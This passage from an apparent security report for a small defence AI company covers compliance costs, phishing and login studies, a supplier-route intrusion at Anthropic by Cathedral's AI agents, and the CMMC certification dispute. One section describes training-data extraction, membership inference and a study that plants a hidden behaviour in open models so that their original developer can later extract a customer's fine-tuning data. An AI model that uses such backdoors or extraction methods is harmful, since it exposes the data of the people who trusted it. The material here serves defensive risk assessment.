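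| Control suppliers and AI assistants | First year | Two hours for each of 15 services, business AI accounts at $30 per person per month | $12,000 |
| Encrypt weights and log copies | First year | 40 hours, then one hour a week | $9,200 |
| Separate environment | First year | 300 hours, eight laptops at $1,500, cloud services at $3,000 a month | $78,000 |
| Plan for captured drones | First year | 160 hours, without new hardware | $16,000 |
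| Rehearse an incident | First year | Six people for two half-days, $10,000 to keep an outside response firm on call | $14,800 |

The total is about $158,000, just under 4% of revenue, excluding the cost of proving compliance under CMMC. This is less than the $216,000 Gordon-Loeb estimate of what the company should spend in its own interest, and the difference of about $58,000 could go towards night-time monitoring. Finding the time may be harder than finding the money, because the ten steps take about 770 hours, or 15 hours a week. The engineer who now manages accounts between other tasks would need two days a week for security.

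The first month's steps block methods that attackers have already used on similar companies. They need little design work and would take about half of one engineer's time that month. Two rules can start the same week at almost no cost: nobody pastes customer files into a public chatbot, and two named people may suspend any account without asking for approval.

ARIA's *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance*, a checklist for companies funded by the British research funder ARIA, lists its actions in a different order. The "fundamental" actions include appointing a board-level lead, listing assets and getting a Cyber Essentials certificate within six months. Checks on job candidates are in a second group, labelled "strongly advised". This order may suit a laboratory whose staff all work in one building, but a defence company that hires remotely should put these checks first, because of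 cases like Company C's.

The separate environment accounts for half the total and could take months to build, so it cannot be ready in the first month. But the company has a legal duty to protect the Army's video from the day it arrives. It should start building the environment early and refuse further sensitive files until the environment is ready, or ask the Army to let its engineers work on a government system. The drone plan can wait only until the drone maker chooses its hardware, because adding a security chip to a finished design is expensive.

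A first classified contract adds much more work. A US company can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, and officials will also examine any foreign owners. The separate environment will not be enough for classified files. Somebody also has to take charge of security under the government's rules. If that became a full-time job, it would cost about $200,000 a year at the same hourly rate, more than all ten steps together.

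The company should therefore ask to do its classified work at the customer's site, and build its own secure rooms only if the contract pays for them. It should also ask, before training starts, how the Army will classify the trained model. If the weights count as classified, the Army might not allow them on a drone that an enemy could shoot down.

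## Experiments on defences and on data leaking from models

Most security advice rests on expert judgement, but researchers have measured how well a few common safeguards work. The most convincing method is a randomised trial, which assigns the safeguard by chance so that people with and without it should otherwise be alike. Several such trials have tested phishing training. The evidence on two-step login comes from records of real accounts, and is less rigorous but suggests a much larger effect than that of phishing training.

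### What phishing training changes

In most phishing training, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page on how to recognise phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report on a trial of this method covering 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The employees received a fake email in each of eight months in 2023.

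The medical centre randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups. Four groups got different training pages, either static or interactive, with advice that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group got an error message and no training.

On average, about 14% of untrained employees and 12% of trained ones clicked on each of the ten emails in the trial, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but Ho and colleagues consider it too small to have much practical value. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 2% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 31% on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

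An attacker may need only one click. If the example company's 25 employees clicked independently at these average rates, training would lower the chance of at least one click from 98% to 96%. The company therefore has to plan for what happens after somebody clicks.

One reason for the weak effect is that people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were about 19% less likely to fall for a later email, but people who finish may be more careful anyway. In a comparison that was not randomised, staff who had just taken the medical centre's required yearly security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

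Earlier trials were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reported a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, in which 801 people in the trained group fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group. The training was voluntary, and the researchers could not tell whether it had made people overconfident. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder.

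Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. The study had no untrained comparison group. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the training page that followed raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. For someone who clicks repeatedly, a passkey is probably more useful than another lesson.

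Reporting looks more promising. University staff reported only 5.6% of the fake emails, but if 25 people each had that chance of reporting a message, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them would report it. Training pages that clearly asked people to report suspicious emails also largely removed the extra risk of a second click. The example company could give its staff one address for suspicious messages and make sure somebody checks it.

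The click rates in these trials may be too high or too low for a small defence AI company. Its engineers may click less often than hospital or university staff, and the San Diego emails bypassed the spam filter, which would have stopped some real ones. But a state-linked attacker can write to one engineer about a job that suits them, which is more persuasive than a mass email about vacations. Nothing in these trials suggests that training alone would protect the company. NIST SP 800-171 requires some training anyway. An hour a year would cost the example company $2,500 in staff time, and it has little reason to buy much more.

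### How much a second login step helps

Two-step login, also called multi-factor authentication, requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, measured its effect on business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. Specialists reviewed the records of suspicious accounts from April to September 2022, and the researchers used a random sample to scale up the results. They estimate that attackers gained control of 1.0071% of accounts without two-step login and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

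If those rates applied to 25 employees with one main account each, the chance of losing at least one account over the five months would fall from about 22% to 0.2%.

Companies chose whether to use two-step login, so the comparison is not a fair experiment. A company that turns it on probably also updates its laptops and closes old accounts, which would lower its risk too. A second test by Meyer and colleagues avoids much of this problem. It examined 7,861 accounts with two-step login where attackers had tried a leaked password. The second step stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and authenticator apps failed about 1% of the time.

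Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still claims that two-step login protects against "over 99% of identity-based attacks". But more than 97% of such attacks are password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, so the 99% figure mostly reflects crude attempts. A defence company also needs to know how well two-step login works against attackers who target the company specifically.

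Google (2019) and researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego, studied attempts to hijack consumer accounts. The study covered more than 350,000 attempts on a sample of 1.2 million users, according to Bitdefender. HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers* gives the results by type of attack.

| Second step | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
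|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of login method makes little difference against bots but a large difference against a determined attacker, who gets past text-message codes about one time in four. The example company's 50 security keys would cost $2,500, the same as an hour of training for everyone. No attack in the study got past a security key, though other attacks might, and keys do not stop staff from giving a malicious program access to their accounts.

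Google's figure was much lower. From mid-2021 it turned on two-step login for 150 million account holders and required it of two million YouTube creators, and it later reported 50% fewer compromised accounts among them (Tom's Guide's *Two-factor authentication works, and Google says it has the numbers*). These users did not choose the feature themselves, so their own caution explains less of the result than it might in Microsoft's comparison. But Google picked people whose phones could receive prompts, most of them could switch the feature off, and the company did not answer questions about how it calculated the 50%, as Culafi reported.

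Requiring a second login step probably reduces the number of stolen accounts at a small company by between 50% and 99%, and by closer to 99% if the company requires it on every account and forbids staff to turn it off. The login studies should apply to small companies better than the phishing training trials do, because startups use the same login pages as everyone else. Even the lowest estimate is several times the relative effect of phishing training, although the training trials counted clicks and the login studies counted stolen accounts.

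### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Two-step login does not help when an attacker finds a flaw in software that already has access to a company's data. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports an example from October 2026 at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. The security startup Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that rewards outside researchers for finding flaws in its systems. Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in through business software from other suppliers.

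Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages on the chat service Slack. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got into a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. The company says the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It has no evidence that anybody else used the flaws, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

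Cathedral called the break-in a "wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. The press accounts rely on a draft of Cathedral's report, and neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot check the details. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Washington Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a serious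 problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026)).

The whole effort took longer than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This suggests that the company's direct defences worked and that the attackers went around them. Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, saying that threats increasingly move through the trusted connections between companies, suppliers and cloud services.

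Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. The example company has 15 cloud services and nobody monitoring them, so it would probably have learned of such a break-in from the attacker. It could at least decide in advance which services it can do without for a week.

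Losing the same kinds of data could hurt a small company more, because a startup may discuss its best ideas in the same chat service it uses for routine messages. Anthropic's weights and code were stored elsewhere, but the example company's dusk method is in one of its chat channels. The company could keep most of that knowledge away from the sales software by moving technical discussions into the separate environment and turning off automatic transcription in technical meetings.

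### How a model gives away its training data

Even if nobody breaks in, a trained model can reveal some of its training data to people who use it. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers fit the examples. A large enough model can memorise some examples individually instead of learning only what they have in common. Memorisation is most likely for examples that appear many times and for unusual ones that no general rule covers.

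Outsiders can exploit memorisation in two main ways. In extraction, they query the model until it reproduces part of a training example. In membership inference, they try to work out whether an item they already have, such as a document or photograph, was in the training set. This can work because models tend to give more confident answers about examples they were trained on.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether training data could be extracted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and found that 604 of them, about a third, matched the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Because they checked only these selected passages, the share does not measure how much of its training data the model had memorised.

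A small company is more likely to fine-tune a model, which means training somebody else's model further on its own data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhexin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a dishonest developer of the original model could extract that data. They planted a hidden behaviour in freely downloadable language models, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples, as a customer might. By querying the fine-tuned models, they recovered word for word up to 76.3% of the questions in the fine-tuning data under realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% under ideal ones.

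Those percentages depend on demanding conditions, because the attacker must have prepared the original model and be able to query the fine-tuned version. The experiment is not evidence that any real developer has prepared a model this way, and an original model that had not been tampered with would leak much less. But a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on the Army's documents should consider who published the original model, and should not let outsiders query the fine-tuned one.

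The example company's product carries less risk of this kind because it returns a list of vehicles, so nobody can make it reproduce the Army's video. Membership inference is still possible in principle. An opponent with a captured drone could show the model photographs of a particular depot and look for unusually confident answers, which might suggest that the Army had filmed there. The photographs would have to resemble the Army's footage closely, and the opponent could easily misread a confident answer about an easy picture as evidence that the model was trained on similar footage.

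Someone who has a model's weights can try more kinds of attack. In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training pictures from the weights of small image classifiers alone. The networks were simple and were trained on only a few hundred pictures, some of them of vehicles. A modern detector trained on thousands of hours of video is a much harder target, and the experiment does not show that the method would work on one. It is still a reason to treat weights retrained on the Army's video as CUI.

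### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Removing duplicates from the training data is the cheapest defence. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Katherine Lee and colleagues had already shown that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original data. They also needed less training and were at least as accurate.

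Drone video contains many near-duplicate frames. At 30 frames a second, a lorry in view for 20 seconds appears in 600 almost identical frames. Keeping one frame every two seconds would leave ten. The measurements come from text, so the benefit for video could be larger or smaller, but the company would save computing time either way. Removing duplicates would not reduce the risk of leaking the image of a rare vehicle that appears in only one frame.

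Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that covers rare examples too. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

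A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is close to zero, training with or without the record gives nearly the same range of models, so anyone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether the record was included.

Suppose an opponent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training set. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits how sure the opponent can become.

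| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty the opponent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At an ε of 8, differential privacy formally guarantees almost no protection, although attackers usually learn much less in practice than the limit allows. A supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε therefore tells customers very little about how strong the protection is.

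In practice, the training program limits how much each example can influence each step and adds random noise. Both make the model less accurate. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind measured this loss of accuracy in image recognition. A model they trained from scratch on a small standard set of pictures with an ε of 8 classified 81.4% correctly, while ordinary models exceed 95%. The loss was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a very large collection of other images. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the fine-tuned model reached 86.7% with an ε of 8, about four points below the best ordinary result at the time, and 83.8% with an ε of 0.5.

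The example company could also train on public footage first and use the noisy method only for the Army's video. It would probably lose more accuracy than De and colleagues did, because ImageNet has more than a million training pictures and noise does more harm when data is scarce. If the model now misses ten vehicles in every hundred, even a four-point loss would mean it misses 14, and soldiers might reasonably prefer the version that leaks more.

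The privacy guarantee also depends on what the company counts as a record. If each frame is a record and one flight supplies 1,000 frames, the guarantee for the whole flight is up to 1,000 times weaker. An ε of 0.5 per frame becomes 500 per flight, which gives no useful protection. To hide the fact that a flight took place, the company would have to treat the entire flight as one record and accept more noise.

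Limits on access reduce accuracy less but give no such guarantee. A company can restrict who queries a model, cap the number of queries and return answers without confidence scores. Hiding the scores may add little protection against membership inference. In 2021 Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that attacks using only the model's final answers could work about as well as those that used the scores. Query limits are useful on a server, where the company can also log each request, but an opponent who captures a drone can query its model without limit.

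For a company of 25 people, leaving a few sensitive recordings out of the training set may be the most practical choice, because a model cannot memorise footage it was never trained on. If the Army says that one site must stay secret, the company's engineers can train the model on similar vehicles filmed elsewhere and test whether it gets worse.

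## Audits, surveys and the dispute over certification

Pentagon contractors that hold CUI have had to use a second login step since 2017, along with the rest of NIST SP 800-171, but for most of that time they have checked their own compliance. Audits suggest that many overrate their compliance. The Pentagon planned to require outside assessors widely from November 2026, but suspended the plan in July, mainly because of the cost to small companies.

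### How well contractors follow the rules

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten contractors that did military research. All ten violated the NIST standard, according to CSIS. Their faults included missing multifactor authentication and known but unfixed software flaws. An audit in 2019 had already found that contractors applied the rules inconsistently, and in late 2023 the inspector general reported that five audits since 2018 had found similar weaknesses.

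Ten contractors are too few to give a failure rate for the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the Pentagon, and research organisations may be worse than average at following such rules. Some of the ten may also have met most of the standard's 110 requirements, since missing even one counts as a violation. A company with a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, has only an 11% chance of meeting them all.

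The Pentagon's scoring system gives a better idea of how serious the gaps are. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. If the example company missed ten five-point requirements, ten three-point ones and 20 one-point ones, it would score 10, although it met 70 of the 110 requirements. It would need at least 88 points to pass Level 2 with gaps still open, and most of the heavily weighted requirements could not be among those gaps.

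Companies calculate this score themselves and enter it in a government database. MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defence technology company whose work includes AI, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true figure was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSE did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 over allegations that included reporting a score of 98 for a computer system that did not exist. Hive Systems, which sells compliance services, points out in *Update on the CMMC Pause* that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaks into its systems.

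Prosecuted cases are bound to be among the worst, but two surveys from August 2026, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, suggest a milder version of the same problem among contractors generally. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt their own scores are right. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the two surveys as consistent.

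Kiteworks sells software for exchanging sensitive files and CyberSheath runs compliance programmes for contractors, so both benefit when contractors worry about security. Still, scores seem to have risen since 2022, when 87% of the 300 contractors in a CyberSheath survey scored below 70. Some of the rise may reflect real security work as a deadline approached, but some may have come after November 2025, when the Pentagon began to make a self-assessment a condition of winning certain contracts, which gave companies a reason to score themselves generously. The surveys can't show how much each contributed, because nobody visits the companies to check their scores.

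None of this evidence is specific to small defence AI companies. A software startup has no factory machines running 20-year-old operating systems, which makes several requirements easier to meet. But it probably has no compliance manager, and the engineer who fills in the form at the example company would be assessing their own work.

### What an outside assessor checks

Under CMMC, an outside assessor examines a company's policies and technical records, interviews its staff and tests selected security measures. The assessment guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller points, and a company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every point under it.

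The example company's engineer might in good faith mark the requirement for a second login step as met, because everyone uses a security key for email, without ever having listed the accounts that can reach the Army's video. An assessor would ask for that list and then ask to see somebody log in. If the list included a labelling contractor's account from last year that still worked with only a password, the company would lose five points and have to fix the account.

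The check also has weaknesses. A company knows when the assessors are coming, and a certificate generally lasts three years, during which staff leave and settings change. The company also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. In January 2025 the inspector general found that the Pentagon had authorised some assessment firms without proof that they met every requirement.

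The example company could not have avoided the visit, because drone video from the Army is clearly related to defence. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, a company may assess itself at Level 2 only if its CUI is not related to defence.

### Two versions, both halted

The Pentagon has now stopped CMMC twice before outside assessments became widespread.

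| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The inspector general finds that contractors protect CUI inconsistently; the Pentagon announces CMMC |
| September 2020 | The Pentagon publishes the first version as an interim rule |
| March 2021 | After about 750 public comments, it begins an internal review |
| November 2021 | It suspends the pilot and announces a simpler version with three levels |
| October 2024 | It publishes the final rule for the simpler version |
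| 10 November 2025 | Phase I begins, with self-assessments |
| 13 July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends Phase II, due to begin on 10 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | The press reports a task force's options for reform |

The official record of the final rule includes the comments and the 2021 review (Federal Register (2024)), and GAO reported the pilot's suspension at the time. Complexity and cost were the main complaints then too. According to GAO's 2026 report, small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, were especially worried about paying for outside assessments.

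Phase II would have required an outside assessment for many contracts that involve CUI. Phase III would have added Level 3 reviews a year later, and Phase IV would have extended the scheme to all covered contracts from November 2028. The Department of War suspended all three phases in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The document claims that CMMC imposes "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and is forcing innovative companies out of defence work.

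Two memoranda carried out the decision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In one, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to add suppliers quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Contracting officers must remove outside assessments from open solicitations as soon as they can, and from existing contracts before they next extend them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026).

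The duty to protect CUI did not change. The example company must still meet the whole standard, assess itself and accept any government inspection. It also carries more of the legal risk, because it alone now vouches for its score. A settlement the size of MORSE's would exceed the company's annual revenue.

MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents either held a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, and had largely kept their security budgets unchanged. The survey comes from Redspin, which sells CMMC services and probably reaches contractors who had already decided to comply.

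### What the cost estimates include

People in this dispute quote figures from $31,000 to $594,000 for what sounds like the same thing.

The lowest figure, about $31,000, is the outside assessor's fee. The Pentagon estimated the total cost of a small company's first outside assessment at about $102,000. The other $71,000 is mostly the company's own work gathering evidence, writing documents and answering questions. At the example company's rate of $100 an hour, that would be about 710 hours, nearly as much time as the earlier estimate for all ten security steps.

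The Pentagon assumed that the company already met the standard, as its contracts require, so its estimate leaves out new equipment, security staff, monitoring and a separate environment for CUI. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that supports small firms, estimates total compliance costs at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself (SBA, 2026).

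The example company earns $4 million a year, or $12 million over the life of a three-year certificate.

| Cost | Amount | Share of one year's revenue | Share of three years' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor's fee | $31,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Whole assessment, including the fee | $102,000 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| SBA total with self-assessment | $388,600 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| SBA total with outside assessment | $593,800 | 14.8% | 4.9% |

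The SBA's figures weaken its argument for the suspension. A company that no longer needs an outside assessor saves at most $205,200 and still has to pay the other $388,600, about 65% of the total. Even that saving looks high, since it is twice what the Pentagon estimated a whole assessment would cost. The SBA's announcement does not break down the totals, so readers cannot tell what the extra money pays for.

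The SBA's total of $593,800 is about $198,000 a year if spread over three years. That is slightly less than the $216,000 a year that the example company should spend on security purely in its own interest under the Gordon-Loeb model. A sensible company would want to spend much of the SBA's total anyway if most of it buys real protection, but the complaint is justified if most of it buys paperwork. The comparison is rough, because the inputs to the model were invented and the SBA does not say how many years its total covers.

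### The case for the suspension

A three-year average doesn't show that a company bidding for its first defence contract has to pay to meet the standard before it has won anything. If the contract is worth $2 million, the company expects a 10% profit and it has a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected profit from the bid is $40,000. It would make no sense to spend $593,800, or even $102,000, on such a bid without expecting many more contracts to follow. An established contractor that met the standard years ago only has to pay for the bid's paperwork.

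Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official who worked on CMMC, warned in 2025 that contractors would pass its cost on to the government and that programmes needed bigger budgets (Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025)). CSIS explains why small firms may not recover that cost. The Pentagon declined industry's request to state that the cost of renewing a certificate would be reimbursable. A company on a fixed-price contract has to guess the cost in advance and include it in its bid, and it recovers nothing if it loses.

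Davies also argues that compliance with the programme "doesn't equal security", as she told a conference in September 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. A certificate records the state of a company's security on one day, while AI-run attacks get faster every month. She also complained that CMMC covers only data and does nothing to keep a factory running during an attack. Some members of Congress share her dislike of one-off checks. House committee language in *MAGA Act Report Language*, published by the Office of Rep. Taylor, encourages the Pentagon to look at commercial tools that monitor contractors continuously.

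Contractors' biggest practical complaint may be that they do not know what they are supposed to protect. Officials have acknowledged that the Pentagon marks CUI inconsistently. If the Army's program office stamps everything it sends as CUI, the example company has to bring more laptops, cloud services and people under the standard. Larger contractors add to the problem when they demand Level 2 from suppliers that hold no CUI. The Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1.

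The claim that companies are leaving is the weak part of the case. The SBA reports that CMMC caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, but it combines the two groups and gives no count of either. Its evidence comes from a manufacturing tour, a telephone hotline and meetings, where firms with a grievance are most likely to speak up. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes Davies as relying on the SBA's reports for the same point, so Davies's statement is not independent evidence.

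Davies also said that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments favoured a pause and some reform. People who want a simpler form and people who want the programme abolished could both have agreed with that, so it is a weaker endorsement than it seems. An internal summary covered 997 responses, of which only 509 came from the defence industry, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which draws on reporting by Federal News Network. These respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what needs protecting. Some objected to the price of outside assessments, but most of the problems they raised would remain without those assessments.

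### The case for outside checks

Defenders of certification point to the eight years in which the government mostly took contractors' word. The audits found serious weaknesses, and at least one company with AI work reported a score 246 points too high. The Cyber AB, the body that accredits assessors, told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks, but it also supports cutting the programme's duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations.

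Self-reporting also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose the example company spends $198,000 a year on compliance, about 5% of its revenue, and raises its prices to cover it. A rival that claims a score of 110 and spends nothing can charge about 5% less. The only difference the Army can see between the two bids is the price. Prosecutors may catch the rival eventually, but MORSE's false score stood for more than two years, and a contract can be over by then.

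An outside check would give the customer a reason to pay for the better-protected supplier. Without that incentive, suppliers may spend too little on security, since most of the harm from a theft seems to fall on others. According to CSIS, stolen weapons data does the same damage whatever the size of the firm that lost it. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) adds that sensitive information and technical data are often held outside government networks, and that a self-assessment is useful but cannot replace an independent one.

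The defenders of certification also have money at stake. The Cyber AB's contract with the Pentagon pays it nothing, so its income has to come from the assessors and trainers who depend on CMMC. Redspin would lose business if outside checks ended, but its proposal is moderate. *Reforming CMMC RFI* recommends keeping independent checks for the riskiest kinds of CUI and contract, and spending less effort on paperwork and more on whether the controls work.

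The case for self-assessment is stronger than its critics usually admit. The threat of prosecution is real, whistleblowers can claim part of any settlement, and an assessor's visit every three years would not catch a company that let its security slide the month after. But prosecution works only when somebody inside the company knows that the score is wrong. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as an engineer never having made a list of accounts, and these are probably more common than fraud in a firm of 25 people.

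This evidence supports both the complaint about cost and the complaint about self-reporting, which concern different things. Companies spend most of the money on meeting the standard, and the suspension does not change that. It removes the cheaper step, which was the only one designed to check whether companies had met the standard.

### Too few assessors

Even strong supporters of CMMC had reason to worry that there would be too few assessors in November 2026. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The SBA claims that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to seek compliance.

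If 633 people work in 211 teams of three, and each team assesses one company a week, they can assess about 10,500 companies in a 50-week year. At that rate, 120,000 companies would take more than eleven years, and each company would need to renew its certificate after three years. The SBA's figure of 120,000 is probably too high for this purpose, because it does not separate out companies that could assess themselves. Half as many companies would still take nearly six years.

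A queue like that also raises prices, and a small company would struggle to outbid a large one for a slot. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. That figure, which appears in much of this debate, seems to be the number of organisations, and the number of individual assessors was already several times higher.

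GAO had warned about this in March 2026. It found that the Pentagon's plans covered six of seven elements of a good strategy. They fell short on the seventh, outside factors that could derail the programme, because the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials told GAO that leaders could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that too many would leave the programme unable to verify anything. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the phase that would have needed the assessors.

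The suspension could make the shortage worse. Assessors without work may find other jobs, and few people will pay for training in a profession the government has just put on hold. If Phase II returns in 2028 with the same requirements, there may be fewer assessors than in 2025.

### Proposals for a cheaper check

The Pentagon gave its task force 60 days, which ran out in September 2026. In late October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems lists the easier ones as consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems the standard covers. The slower ones on its list include giving credit for other security certificates, changing the deadlines for closing gaps and moving to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force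 also discussed restarting Phase II for a narrower group of companies. The Pentagon had approved none of this by the end of October.

Better marking might save the example company more than any change to the assessment. If the Army decided that only video from three sensitive sites was CUI, the company could keep those files in its separate environment, open to a handful of people, and do the rest of its work on ordinary laptops. Moving to Revision 3 could add work at first, because a company that had just written its documents for Revision 2 would have to revise them.

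To help small firms with the cash problem, CSIS proposes ten-year SBA loans for one-off costs. Companies could repay the loans through their contract rates, and those that meet performance targets would qualify for forgiveness. Repaying a loan of $594,000 would cost the example company $59,400 a year before interest, about 1.5% of revenue. But the certificate lasts only three years, so the company would have to renew it at least three times before it had repaid the loan. CSIS also suggests grants, and the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would create grants for outside assessments, according to iQuasar's *Senate NDAA Proposes a CMMC Grant Program*.

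Its other ideas would cost the government less. The Pentagon could stop larger contractors from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 would do, define more tightly which systems an assessment covers, and make clear which costs it will reimburse. Each would lower the cost of compliance without weakening the protection of sensitive information. These changes would most help companies that only just fall under the rules, and the example company is clearly covered by them.

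Continuous monitoring, which Davies and the House committee favour, deserves some caution. Software that reports a company's settings every day would have revealed the forgotten account within hours instead of three years. But it would not show whether an engineer had emailed camera drawings to a friend, and whoever runs it would hold a live list of weaknesses at thousands of defence suppliers, which would be very useful to an intelligence service.

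A narrower restart seems the most promising of these options for companies like the one in the example. Assessors are scarce, so they should go where a theft would do the most harm. They would probably still visit a firm with only 25 employees if it holds Army video and builds a model the Army relies on. A short technical visit to test logins, backups and the limits of the separate environment would catch more of the faults that attackers use than a review of policy documents would.

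### Whether certified firms are breached less often

Nobody has published a comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified contractors, so neither supporters nor opponents can show whether certification prevents thefts. Supporters can show that self-reported scores are unreliable, and opponents can show that compliance is expensive.

Certification probably brings some benefit. The standard requires a second login step, and records of real accounts suggest that this cuts account thefts by at least half. It also requires companies to close unused accounts, fix known flaws and keep logs, all of which would have hindered the intrusions of autumn 2026. But recommended practices did not keep an advanced AI model out of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. Neither the account records nor the simulation measured the effect of certification itself.

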